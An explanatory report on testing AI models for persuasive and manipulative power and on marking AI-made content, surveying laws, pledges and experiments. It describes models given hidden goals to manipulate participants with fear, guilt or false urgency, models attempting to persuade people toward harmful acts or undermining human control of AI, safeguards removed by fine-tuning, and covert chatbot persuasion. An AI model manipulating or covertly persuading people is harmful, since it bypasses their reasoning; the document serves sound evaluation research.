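# Developer duties to test AI models for persuasive power and to mark AI-generated content

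## What are AI developers being asked to do about persuasion and AI-made content?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models are being asked to do two things to stop those models from misleading people. The first is to measure, before and after release, how far a model can change what people believe or do. The second is to mark the text, pictures, sound and video it produces so that someone can later find out that a machine made them. Marking AI-generated content is now a legal duty in the European Union, and many US states require a disclosure on deceptive political deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made imitations of real people. Testing for persuasion, however, rests mostly on codes of practice and companies' own policies.

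Persuasion tests and content marking address different problems. Suppose an election campaign uses a chatbot to text voters and persuade them to support its candidate, and also circulates an AI-generated video in which the opponent appears to say something they never said. A persuasion test would measure how many voters change their minds after talking with the chatbot, and whether it persuades them with facts or with fear. Marking would help a voter, a journalist or a social network discover that a model made the video. The mark wouldn't show how convincing the video is, and a chatbot that discloses that it is a machine may still be very good at changing how people vote.

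Both parts of the example had counterparts in the US midterm elections of November 2026. CBS News, in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), reported that a growing number of campaigns were trying chatbots that text voters. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used one, though he described himself as "personally pretty against AI." Campaigns give the chatbot approved material and instructions on how to engage people. It can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds.

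In *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, Dale Leal (2026) reported more than 200 political commercials made with AI. Ken Paxton, the Republican nominee for a US Senate seat in Texas, released an ad featuring an AI-generated double of the Democratic nominee, James Talarico. The double repeated real remarks by Talarico, but with some wording changed and some context removed, according to Walker (2026) in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*. On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated and linked to Russia falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools later repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Marking the video as AI-generated would have done little to help voters who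 saw the claim only in a chatbot's answer.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is changing someone's beliefs or actions through communication, by fair or unfair means. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, divided it into two kinds. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Deception is a type of manipulation that creates a false belief. Threats count as coercion rather than persuasion.

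If the campaign's chatbot sets out the candidate's voting record on hospital funding to a voter who asked about hospitals, that is rational persuasion. If it detects that a voter is afraid of losing a job and exploits that fear until the voter stops weighing anything else, that is manipulation, even if every sentence is true. If it falsely tells the voter that polling day has moved, that is deception.

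El-Sayed and colleagues conceded that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice. In their example, a fitness coach cites the proven health benefits of exercise while also shaming a client about their body. Philosophers have not settled the definition of manipulation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) discusses an influential account on which manipulation is hidden influence. That account fits deception well but fits guilt trips and nagging badly, since most people would call them manipulative even though the target can hardly fail to notice them. There is also no consensus on whether a surgeon manipulates a patient by accurately saying that an operation has a 90% survival rate, knowing that the patient would be less likely to agree on hearing the equally accurate 10% fatality rate. Anyone who wants to count a model's manipulative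 messages has to start by listing what counts, and some of the entries will be open to dispute.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguished two kinds of harm. Process harm lies in the attempt itself, because manipulation tries to bypass a person's ability to reason. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the resulting belief or action is bad for the person. If a chatbot tries to frighten a voter, the voter suffers process harm even if the attempt fails. Fair persuasion can also lead to bad outcomes. El-Sayed and colleagues imagined a person who is convinced by good arguments to give a child a nutritious meal, but cannot know that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

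Persuasive models can be useful, because people willingly seek out persuasion when they want to lose weight, learn a skill or quit smoking. *AI-Enabled Personalized Smoking Cessation Intervention With the Aipaca Chatbot*, a feasibility study, describes several chatbots built for smokers. Florence, a virtual adviser from the World Health Organization, helps people set a date for quitting, make a plan and reach a local quitline. Another chatbot uses motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out the smoker's own reasons to stop. A model that could not persuade anyone would be useless for this work, and much of what makes a model useful here would presumably also help it persuade voters. A high score on a persuasion test is therefore not proof of danger, because the purpose and method of persuasion matter as much as its power.

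The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, bans manipulative techniques that distort behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban can apply even if no human intended to deceive. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban allow "lawful persuasion". According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), such persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it must explain the AI system's objectives and functioning. On that reading, a chatbot that opens by naming the campaign it works for is more likely to qualify than one that poses as a neighbour.

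### Who can see and control what

Four parties are involved when a model affects a voter. The provider, or developer, builds the model or system and puts it on the market. The deployer, which in the example is the campaign, uses it in its own work. A platform distributes content that others have made, and the audience receives it.

| Party | What it can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Test results; conversations on its own servers, within its privacy rules | Training, safeguards, terms of use, whether output carries a mark |
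| Deployer (the campaign) | Its own instructions, its list of voters, the replies | What the chatbot argues and to whom; whether the video has a label |
| Platform (a social network) | The uploaded file, any mark still in it, how far it spreads | Whether to label, limit or remove the video |
| Audience (voters) | The message or video as it arrives | Whether to believe it, check it or pass it on |

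The provider usually knows the most about the model's abilities but the least about how it is being used. It can learn from a trial that its model shifts opinions, but it may not know that a customer is texting undecided voters in one county. The campaign knows this but has no reason to test whether its messages are fair. Social media platforms get involved late, and although they can inspect the video, they can't see the chatbot's conversations, which are private text messages that never pass through a social network.

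The European Commission's guidelines make providers of general-purpose AI systems partly responsible for preventing misuse. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that providers should build in safeguards, forbid deployers to use the system for banned practices, and give them instructions on human oversight. These measures work while the provider runs the model, but mostly don't work for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, pointed out that once people run a model on their own machines, its developer cannot see or control what it generates. A campaign that wanted an unmarked video could look for an open-weight generator.

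### Four ways to identify AI-made content

A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself. Srinivasan compared the usual method for text to loading dice. A language model can usually continue a sentence with any of several words, and the developer uses a secret rule to make some of them more likely. Readers don't notice, but a detector built with the rule can check whether those words appear more often than they would by chance. Pictures, sound and video hold more detail than text, so there is more room to hide a pattern. But each developer can build a detector only for its own watermark. A platform that wants to check the campaign's video would have to try one detector after another, and none of them would catch a video from a generator that uses no watermark.

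Metadata is information attached to a file, separate from the picture or sound. It can record which program made the file and what edits followed, and a cryptographic signature can reveal later tampering with that record. Metadata is also easy to lose, for example when a voter posts a screenshot of the video instead of the original file.

A visible label is a notice for people, such as an "AI-generated" caption or the five coloured squares in the corner of early images from OpenAI's DALL-E generator. People can read a label without special software, but they can also crop it out. Laws and standards often use "marking" for signals meant for machines and "labelling" for notices meant for people.

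An after-the-fact detector is a separate machine-learning model that looks for small, systematic differences between human and AI work. It needs no help from whoever made the content, so it is the only one of the four approaches that could, in principle, catch a video whose maker deliberately left it unmarked. But it has no planted signal to look for and relies on how closely the content resembles AI work, and Srinivasan judged watermarks to be more accurate.

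Every detector makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a false alarm, such as flagging genuine footage as AI-made. A false negative is a miss, such as failing to flag a fabricated video. For a watermark detector, a false positive means finding a mark in something that has none. Making a detector more sensitive normally reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

When fakes are rare, even a detector with a low error rate can flag mostly genuine content. For example, a platform might check a million videos, of which 1,000 are AI-made, with a detector that catches 90% of the AI-made videos and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch 900 AI-made videos and miss 100, but it would also flag 9,990 genuine ones. Only about one in twelve flagged videos would be AI-made. Srinivasan thought that even a 1% false positive rate was unlikely to be good enough for uses such as spam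 filtering or education.

Nate Persily of Stanford told Walker that he worries less about AI-made media duping people than about bad actors dismissing something real as one more deepfake. In an election, a false positive from a watermark detector would give that excuse to a politician caught on camera. A missing watermark doesn't show whether footage is real, because the detector can't distinguish real footage from an unmarked fake.

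### From pledges to law

On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to a set of promises. The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) lists eight. The fifth was to develop watermarks, provenance records (information on where content came from) or both, along with tools to check whether a given item came from the company's own system. The White House's press fact sheet referred broadly to users knowing "when content is AI generated", but the commitment covered only audio and visual content. It would have applied to the campaign's video but not to the text its chatbot wrote.

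The commitments on persuasion were weaker. The companies promised red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults, with special attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, tool use, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias and discrimination. The list did not name persuasion, and although a company could have counted it as a societal risk, nothing required it to do so.

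The following week, the education company DeepLearning.AI published *Bravo to AI Companies That Agreed to Voluntary Commitments*, a letter that called most of the promises too vague to measure but said watermarking was concrete enough to test the voluntary approach. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the promises "an important bridge to government action". Apple signed in July 2024.

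Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, later broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had made public by the end of 2024. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Marking scored highest of the eight commitments, at 92%, but that overstates the industry's performance because many of the companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. Among the eight companies that did make them, the average was 84%, and Apple scored zero. The scores measure published evidence of effort, not whether watermarks survived on social networks or voters saw labels. Wang and colleagues also found that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor whether companies kept their commitments.

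The companies' promises remained in place after the next administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. The companies had intended to keep them until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and regulation on marking AI-generated content has begun to do so. *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU for companies* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU's duty began on August 2, 2026. The United States still has almost no federal legislation on the subject, and the state rules are open to dispute. In New York, Democrats asked election officials to investigate a Republican campaign's AI ad over allegedly missing labels, and the Republican candidate replied that the ad was satire.

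Unlike marking, persuasion testing has not become a legal requirement. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers harmful manipulation, but Akbulut and colleagues describe the code as voluntary. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) explains that Google DeepMind has added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. Part of the reason for the gap may be practical. An inspector can check a file for a mark, but testing whether a chatbot manipulates voters requires recruiting people, having them talk to the chatbot, and deciding which of the resulting changes in their views were unfair. Akbulut and colleagues also held that researchers cannot defend inducing real harm in an experiment, so they studied low-level harms as a sign of the larger risk.

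## What should a test of a model's persuasive power measure?

The most direct way to find out whether a model changes minds is a randomised trial, the method that medical researchers use to find out whether a drug works. Suppose a developer wants to know how well its model could argue for higher hospital spending. It would take these steps:

1. Recruit people and ask how strongly they support higher spending, on a scale from 0 to 100.
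2. Assign each person at random to talk with the model, with a human persuader or, as a control, with a chatbot that discusses an unrelated subject.
3. Ask the question again straight after the conversation.
4. Ask it once more several weeks later.

The model's effect is the mean score of the people who talked with it minus the mean score of the control group. People's answers can also shift because of the day's news, or because they guess what the researchers hope to hear. A developer that only compared answers before and after the conversation would count those shifts as part of the model's effect. Random assignment keeps the groups alike at the start. If people could choose their group, those who picked the chatbot might already be easier to persuade.

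*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports trials of this kind with 6,923 people. In most of the trials, participants rated a UK policy proposal, exchanged messages with an AI model or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. Between 3.5% and 5% of participants dropped out after meeting their partner, and in two of the four studies the dropout rate differed between groups. Uneven dropout can bias a trial, because if people annoyed by a persuader leave before the second survey, those who remain will look more persuaded than the whole group was. The researchers calculated how large this bias could be, and even after allowing for it, the AI was still more persuasive than the human persuaders.

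### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 1,000 people talk with the model and 1,000 have the control conversation. Afterwards their mean scores are 58 and 52 respectively, so the effect is 6 points. Individual scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 25 points. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone might move the result, is 25 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or about 1.12 points. The 95% interval is the effect plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.8 to 8.2 points. The model almost certainly persuades people, but its effect could be nearer four points or nearer eight.

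Comparing two models is much harder. If a new release is truly 1 point more persuasive than the old one, the number of people needed for each model is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 1² ≈ 9,800.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. By the same formula, detecting a 6-point effect takes only about 270 people per group, and halving the difference to be detected quadruples the required sample.

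A comparison of two models would therefore take about 19,600 people. At 20 minutes each and £12 an hour, roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues paid, participants alone would cost about £78,000, and a developer would have to pay again for the next release. Recording people's beliefs before they talk to a model reduces the number needed, because the analysis can then remove differences that already existed. If scores before and after the conversation had a correlation of 0.8, about 3,500 people per model would be enough.

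Small trials can also be falsely reassuring. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, pointed to Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, which found no evidence that the model manipulated people more effectively than earlier models. The average odds of belief change had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5, but there was too little data to tell whether the increase was real or due to chance.

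### Design choices that change the answer

A 6-point effect means little without a human baseline, since a volunteer with a leaflet might do as well. The model's measured advantage also depends on which humans it is compared with. In the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI beat randomly chosen online workers by 8.2 points but elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters had three weeks' notice, paid research time and cash bonuses. A developer that tests only against online workers would overstate its model's advantage over a professional campaign.

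A test should use the same format as the threat it is meant to assess. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests built on single messages may underestimate how persuasive chatbots are, because chatbots can answer a person's objections as they come up. It also criticises OpenAI's 2024 assessment of its o1 model for relying mainly on raters' impressions of how persuasive a message was. Such impressions rarely correlate with how far the message changes minds.

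Akbulut and colleagues describe conflicting evidence on how much personalisation increases persuasion. One team found that messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while another found only small gains, but the two teams may have meant different things by personalisation. A trial with anonymous strangers cannot show how persuasive a model would be if it had a campaign's file on each voter. Testers who care about that threat have to give the model such details about participants in one group and withhold them in another.

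Changes in opinion are also an unreliable guide to changes in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults in which models urged people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt, the effect on support for a petition had almost no correlation with the effect on signing it (r = 0.05). Fifteen data points are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the second experiment supports the same conclusion. Of the eight strategies it compared, giving people information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures. A developer that measured only opinions could therefore misidentify the most dangerous prompt.

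Without a follow-up, testers can't tell a lasting change of mind from a passing one. When the team that had tested AI against debaters contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

A test that measures only belief change also cannot show whether the model was honest. Hackenburg and colleagues used software to extract the factual claims from each conversation and check them against the web. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants mostly could not tell when their partner was making things up. A trial without a fact-check could therefore give the same score to a model that informs people and one that misleads them.

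Finally, testers have to decide how hard to try to make the model persuasive. A propagandist would try many prompts, keep the best one and perhaps retrain the model, so a developer that tests only the model's default behaviour may badly underestimate how persuasive an abuser could make it. The default behaviour is still worth measuring, because it is what ordinary users encounter.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation studies

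A test should measure efficacy and propensity separately. Efficacy is how far a model's messages change beliefs or behaviour. Propensity is how often the model attempts persuasion or uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India.

The studies covered public policy, finance and health. In the policy studies, participants gave their views on a national issue. In finance they divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and one with fewer risks. About a third of participants in each domain read a set of one-sided cards, and the rest had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. The researchers told the model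 to use specific manipulative tactics with half of the participants who talked to it ("explicit steering"). For the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive or invent facts ("non-explicit steering").

Afterwards, participants stated their view again and made two choices that seemed to have real consequences. They could sign a petition or ask to speak to an adviser, and they could put some of their bonus payment towards a donation, an investment or a supplement trial. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

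The results are odds ratios, which compare the model with the cards. In finance, among people who began on the side opposite the one the model promoted, 327 changed sides under explicit steering and 175 did not, so the odds of changing sides were 1.869. Among the card readers, 153 changed sides and 282 did not, for odds of 0.543. Dividing 1.869 by 0.543 gives an odds ratio of 3.44. A ratio of 1 would mean the model did no better than the cards. In the table, the explicit-steering figure comes before the slash and the non-explicit figure after it. An asterisk means the 95% interval excludes 1.

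| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened an existing view | 1.46* / 1.39* | 4.76* / 3.53* | 1.04 / 0.73* |
| Changed sides | 2.10* / 1.83* | 3.44* / 3.05* | 1.42* / 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or sought advice | 1.34* / 1.25* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52* / 1.38* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Success in one domain did not predict success in another. The model had its largest effects on beliefs in finance and its smallest in health, where the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening views. The cards may explain part of this gap, because they set a much higher baseline in health. The health cards imitated reviews from a focus group, and 58% of their readers strengthened their view, compared with 17% for the finance cards. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable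 in health, perhaps because its safeguards on medical topics made it stick closely to its instructions.

To measure propensity, the researchers used another AI model to look for eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and attacks on an out-group. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the two conditions did not differ significantly in any public policy outcome, so the more frequent manipulation produced no detectable gain in persuasion.

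People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These are only correlations. A model might appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting, in which case guilt would look ineffective even if it helped a little.

The evidence for separating efficacy from propensity is strongest in public policy, the only domain where the researchers counted cues. In other domains, explicit steering did work better on some measures, strengthening more views in finance and changing more minds in health. Even so, a developer can't use a count of manipulative messages in place of a trial. Nor can a trial replace the count, because a model that frightens people without persuading them would pass an efficacy test.

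Results also differed by country, significantly so in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action or spend money in the policy and health studies, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. Because the researchers pooled the experimental conditions for this analysis, it shows that people in the three countries responded differently to the exercise, but it is weaker evidence that the model's effect differed.

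### The Attempt-to-Persuade Eval

No ethical trial can measure how well a model recruits people for terrorism, but researchers can test whether it will try. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI and several universities, introduces the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval (APE) to do this.

APE has 600 topics, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and clear harms such as kidnapping or mass murder. The researchers instruct the model under test to persuade a user of a statement. A second model plays a user who initially disagrees, and the two talk for three rounds. A third model judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade, and a fourth identifies refusals. The score doesn't depend on whether the simulated user is persuaded.

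The 2025 results exposed a gap in safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused all 100 direct requests for help with harmful acts, but when the researchers told it to persuade someone else to commit the same acts, it tried in 59 of 100 cases. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in around 30% of cases. Kowal and colleagues also used OpenAI's own customisation service to retrain GPT-4o and remove its safeguards. Its refusal rates on the harmful topics had ranged from 9% to 39%, and they fell to between 0% and 2%. A test of the unmodified model can therefore reveal little about what a determined abuser could do with it.

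FAR.AI reported the problem to Google. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reports that the newest version of Gemini 2.5 was by then more than 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme positions than earlier versions. But when Kowal and colleagues reran the test in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including those on torture and child sexual abuse, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 complied with almost no requests on the clearly harmful topics. Those two also refused 15–20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or undermine human control, which earlier models had almost never refused.

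Gemini 3 Pro's score depended heavily on its reasoning setting and the prompt. It attempted harmful persuasion about 90% of the time at low reasoning effort and about 25% at high. Removing two sentences from the prompt, one of which called the exercise a research study, left the rate at 75%. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at every reasoning level, so the difference between companies is real, but a single score for Gemini 3 Pro would be misleading. All three companies have since released newer models, and rates varied so much between Gemini releases that the ranking may no longer hold.

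APE and Google DeepMind's studies measure different kinds of propensity. APE counts any attempt to persuade, even a calm and well-reasoned one, as long as someone has ordered the model to make it, so it largely tests whether the model obeys a bad instruction. Google DeepMind counted manipulative tactics on ordinary subjects, including those the model used without being told to manipulate. King notes that the company separately tests its safeguards on topics such as terrorism and child safety.

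### Simulated listeners and AI judges

Since recruiting people is slow and expensive, some developers and researchers use a second model as the listener and record whether its position changes. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's o4-mini played a voter while other models tried to move it towards a randomly chosen position. Nearly all of them succeeded more than half the time. A test like this is cheap enough to repeat for every release, and using the same model as the voter each time makes the scores comparable. But the scores measure how easily o4-mini changes position, and chatbots may agree with an argument for reasons that have nothing to do with how people think.

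Researchers are studying how well models can simulate people's responses to persuasion. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) gives models arguments that people had read and compares the models' judgements with the changes of mind those people reported. It notes that models can reproduce the spread of opinion across broad demographic groups but misrepresent particular subgroups and topics. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a simulator that breaks each message into separate claims and updates a network of linked beliefs according to the rules of probability before writing the listener's reply. The accompanying human trials had only 171 participants, 24 of them in the audio version, which is weak evidence that the simulator would be reliable across topics and countries.

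Simulated listeners can change how the tested model behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced people with a model playing a participant, the share of responses with manipulative cues rose from 30.3% to 64.5% under explicit steering, and from 8.8% to 22.3% under non-explicit steering. In APE, with GPT-4o as the persuader, changing the listener from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro cut the persuader's refusal rate on harmful topics from 28% to 19%.

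AI judges are more dependable, provided the question is simple. APE's judge agreed with the majority of human labellers 84% of the time on whether a message was an attempt to persuade. It failed when Kowal and colleagues used it to grade the strength of an attempt on a 100-step scale, because it repeatedly gave certain values, such as 85. Google DeepMind's judge was 95% accurate on clear examples of manipulative cues but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones. Human experts might not settle those cases either, because the definition of manipulation is so disputed.

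A sensible approach would use simulations to screen each release for willingness to persuade and for manipulative tactics, and reserve human trials for measuring how well the model persuades people. A sharp rise in scores on the cheaper simulations could then trigger a human trial.

### From a trial to society

The harm a persuasive model could do depends on its effect on each person, how many people it reaches, how long the effect lasts and what each conversation costs. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that research has focused too much on the effect per person. A model that moves opinion by 10 points but talks to 1,000 people has a smaller total effect than one that moves it by 1 point and talks to a million.

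Chen and colleagues combined the four quantities into a cost per persuaded voter. In their trial, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. Recruiting each participant through a paid survey site cost about $2.39, and dividing that by the lasting effect of 0.05 gives $48 per persuaded voter. The figure rose to $74 when they recruited people through ads on Meta's platforms for unpaid conversations. They estimated $100 for a conventional video ad.

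Chen and colleagues' comparison with video ads is lopsided because it assumes that ads would keep only 1% of their experimental effect in the real world, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they surveyed, while the chatbot would keep all of its effect. At the median estimate of 14%, the ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. Reach was also a problem. 8,253 Meta users saw an ad offering $1 to talk with the chatbot, but only 73 conversations got as far as a second message from the user.

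The effect measured in a test conversation can be very different from the effect of everyday use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026) reports a field experiment in which 3,160 people used a chatbot for several weeks. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation in a survey moved them by 0.36. On the scale in the worked example, these effects are less than 1 point and 9 points. The two conditions also differed in openness and focus, so the gap can't be attributed to setting alone. Still, it shows that a developer can't estimate a chatbot's total effect by multiplying the result of one test conversation by the number of users.

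Before release, a developer can measure the effect of a conversation under test conditions and the computing cost, which was about five cents per conversation for Chen and colleagues. To measure how long the effect lasts, it must either delay release for weeks or get the result after release. It cannot observe reach or the cost of winning people's attention before release, because both depend on who deploys the model and how many people agree to talk with it. A provider could later estimate reach from conversations on its own servers, but not for an open-weight model.

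## How persuasive have AI models proved in experiments?

In paid text conversations, leading AI models change people's opinions more than champion debaters or professional canvassers do. But a chatbot's hidden arguments had almost no effect in a large field experiment on everyday chatbot use, where the subject had to come up naturally. These results are compatible because a model can be very persuasive in a conversation that hardly anyone would choose to have.

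AI's persuasive advantage over humans is recent. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 in which AI was on average about as persuasive as people. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that, with models from the GPT-4 generation, interactive conversations were not clearly more persuasive than a single generic message.

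### AI against debaters and canvassers

The strongest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford. In three of their four studies, Hackenburg and colleagues had AI models and people argue for one of ten UK policy positions, and compared the effects with those of a chat about a neutral subject. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, all of which now have successors. Effects are in points on a 0–100 agreement scale.

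| Human persuaders | Who they were | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | The best 87 of 1,154 online workers after four rounds | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |

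Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

The researchers then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards the debaters were 1 point more persuasive, which could have been chance, and still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to about 55 words per message and made it wait 92 seconds, it did no better than the coached debaters.

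Hackenburg and colleagues think AI persuades better than humans because it delivers more information. The limits cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across the human and AI groups, persuasion rose with the number of claims. That fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the limits changed length, speed and the number of claims at once. The rules may also have made the humans less persuasive by barring them from pasting in prepared answers, which a campaign volunteer might do.

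The fourth study measured donations. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus, a small but real sum. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and Claude by 21.3p, more than three times as much. In the petition experiments described in the previous section, Hackenburg and colleagues also found large effects on behaviour. Talking with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

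### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of why some models persuade better than others. It covered 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues, and compared the effects of model size, prompts, personalisation and post-training (the further training that turns a raw model into a usable product).

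| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a "reward model", in open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a "reward model", in commercial models | 0.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

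The reward model was a second AI model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would persuade a person most. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked one. This raised the effect of a small open-weight Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone can therefore build a persuasive chatbot from a small model whose developer can't enforce safeguards.

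Personalisation added less than 1 point to the models' persuasive effect, whichever method the researchers used. They gave the models a person's stated opinion and reasons and, in some versions, details such as age and political party. An assistant might collect much more information over years of use, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect in that case.

### Elections and campaign ads

In late 2025 Nature published *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, a set of experiments in which participants talked with a chatbot that argued for a leading candidate before one of three national elections. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that among more than 2,300 Americans, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional ads tested in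 2016 and 2020. A chatbot supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

A warmer view of a candidate doesn't always change a vote. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, about one in 25 American participants said they had changed how they intended to vote, compared with about one in ten in Canada and Poland. The chatbots were also better at weakening a preference than reinforcing one. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the experiments, reports that people who talked with a chatbot supporting their own candidate became only slightly more favourable towards that candidate. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a similar pattern on issues such as housing and immigration,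 where conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days but never increased it.

Newer models also persuaded people more than campaign ads did. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. In their first experiment, AI raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the effects were 13.6 points for AI and 5.9 for the ad, but the ad figure came from an earlier study because a technical fault had replaced the video with a blank page. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, whereas a typical conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. The results therefore show that a conversation persuades more than an ad, but not that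 it persuades more for the time a voter spends or the money a campaign spends.

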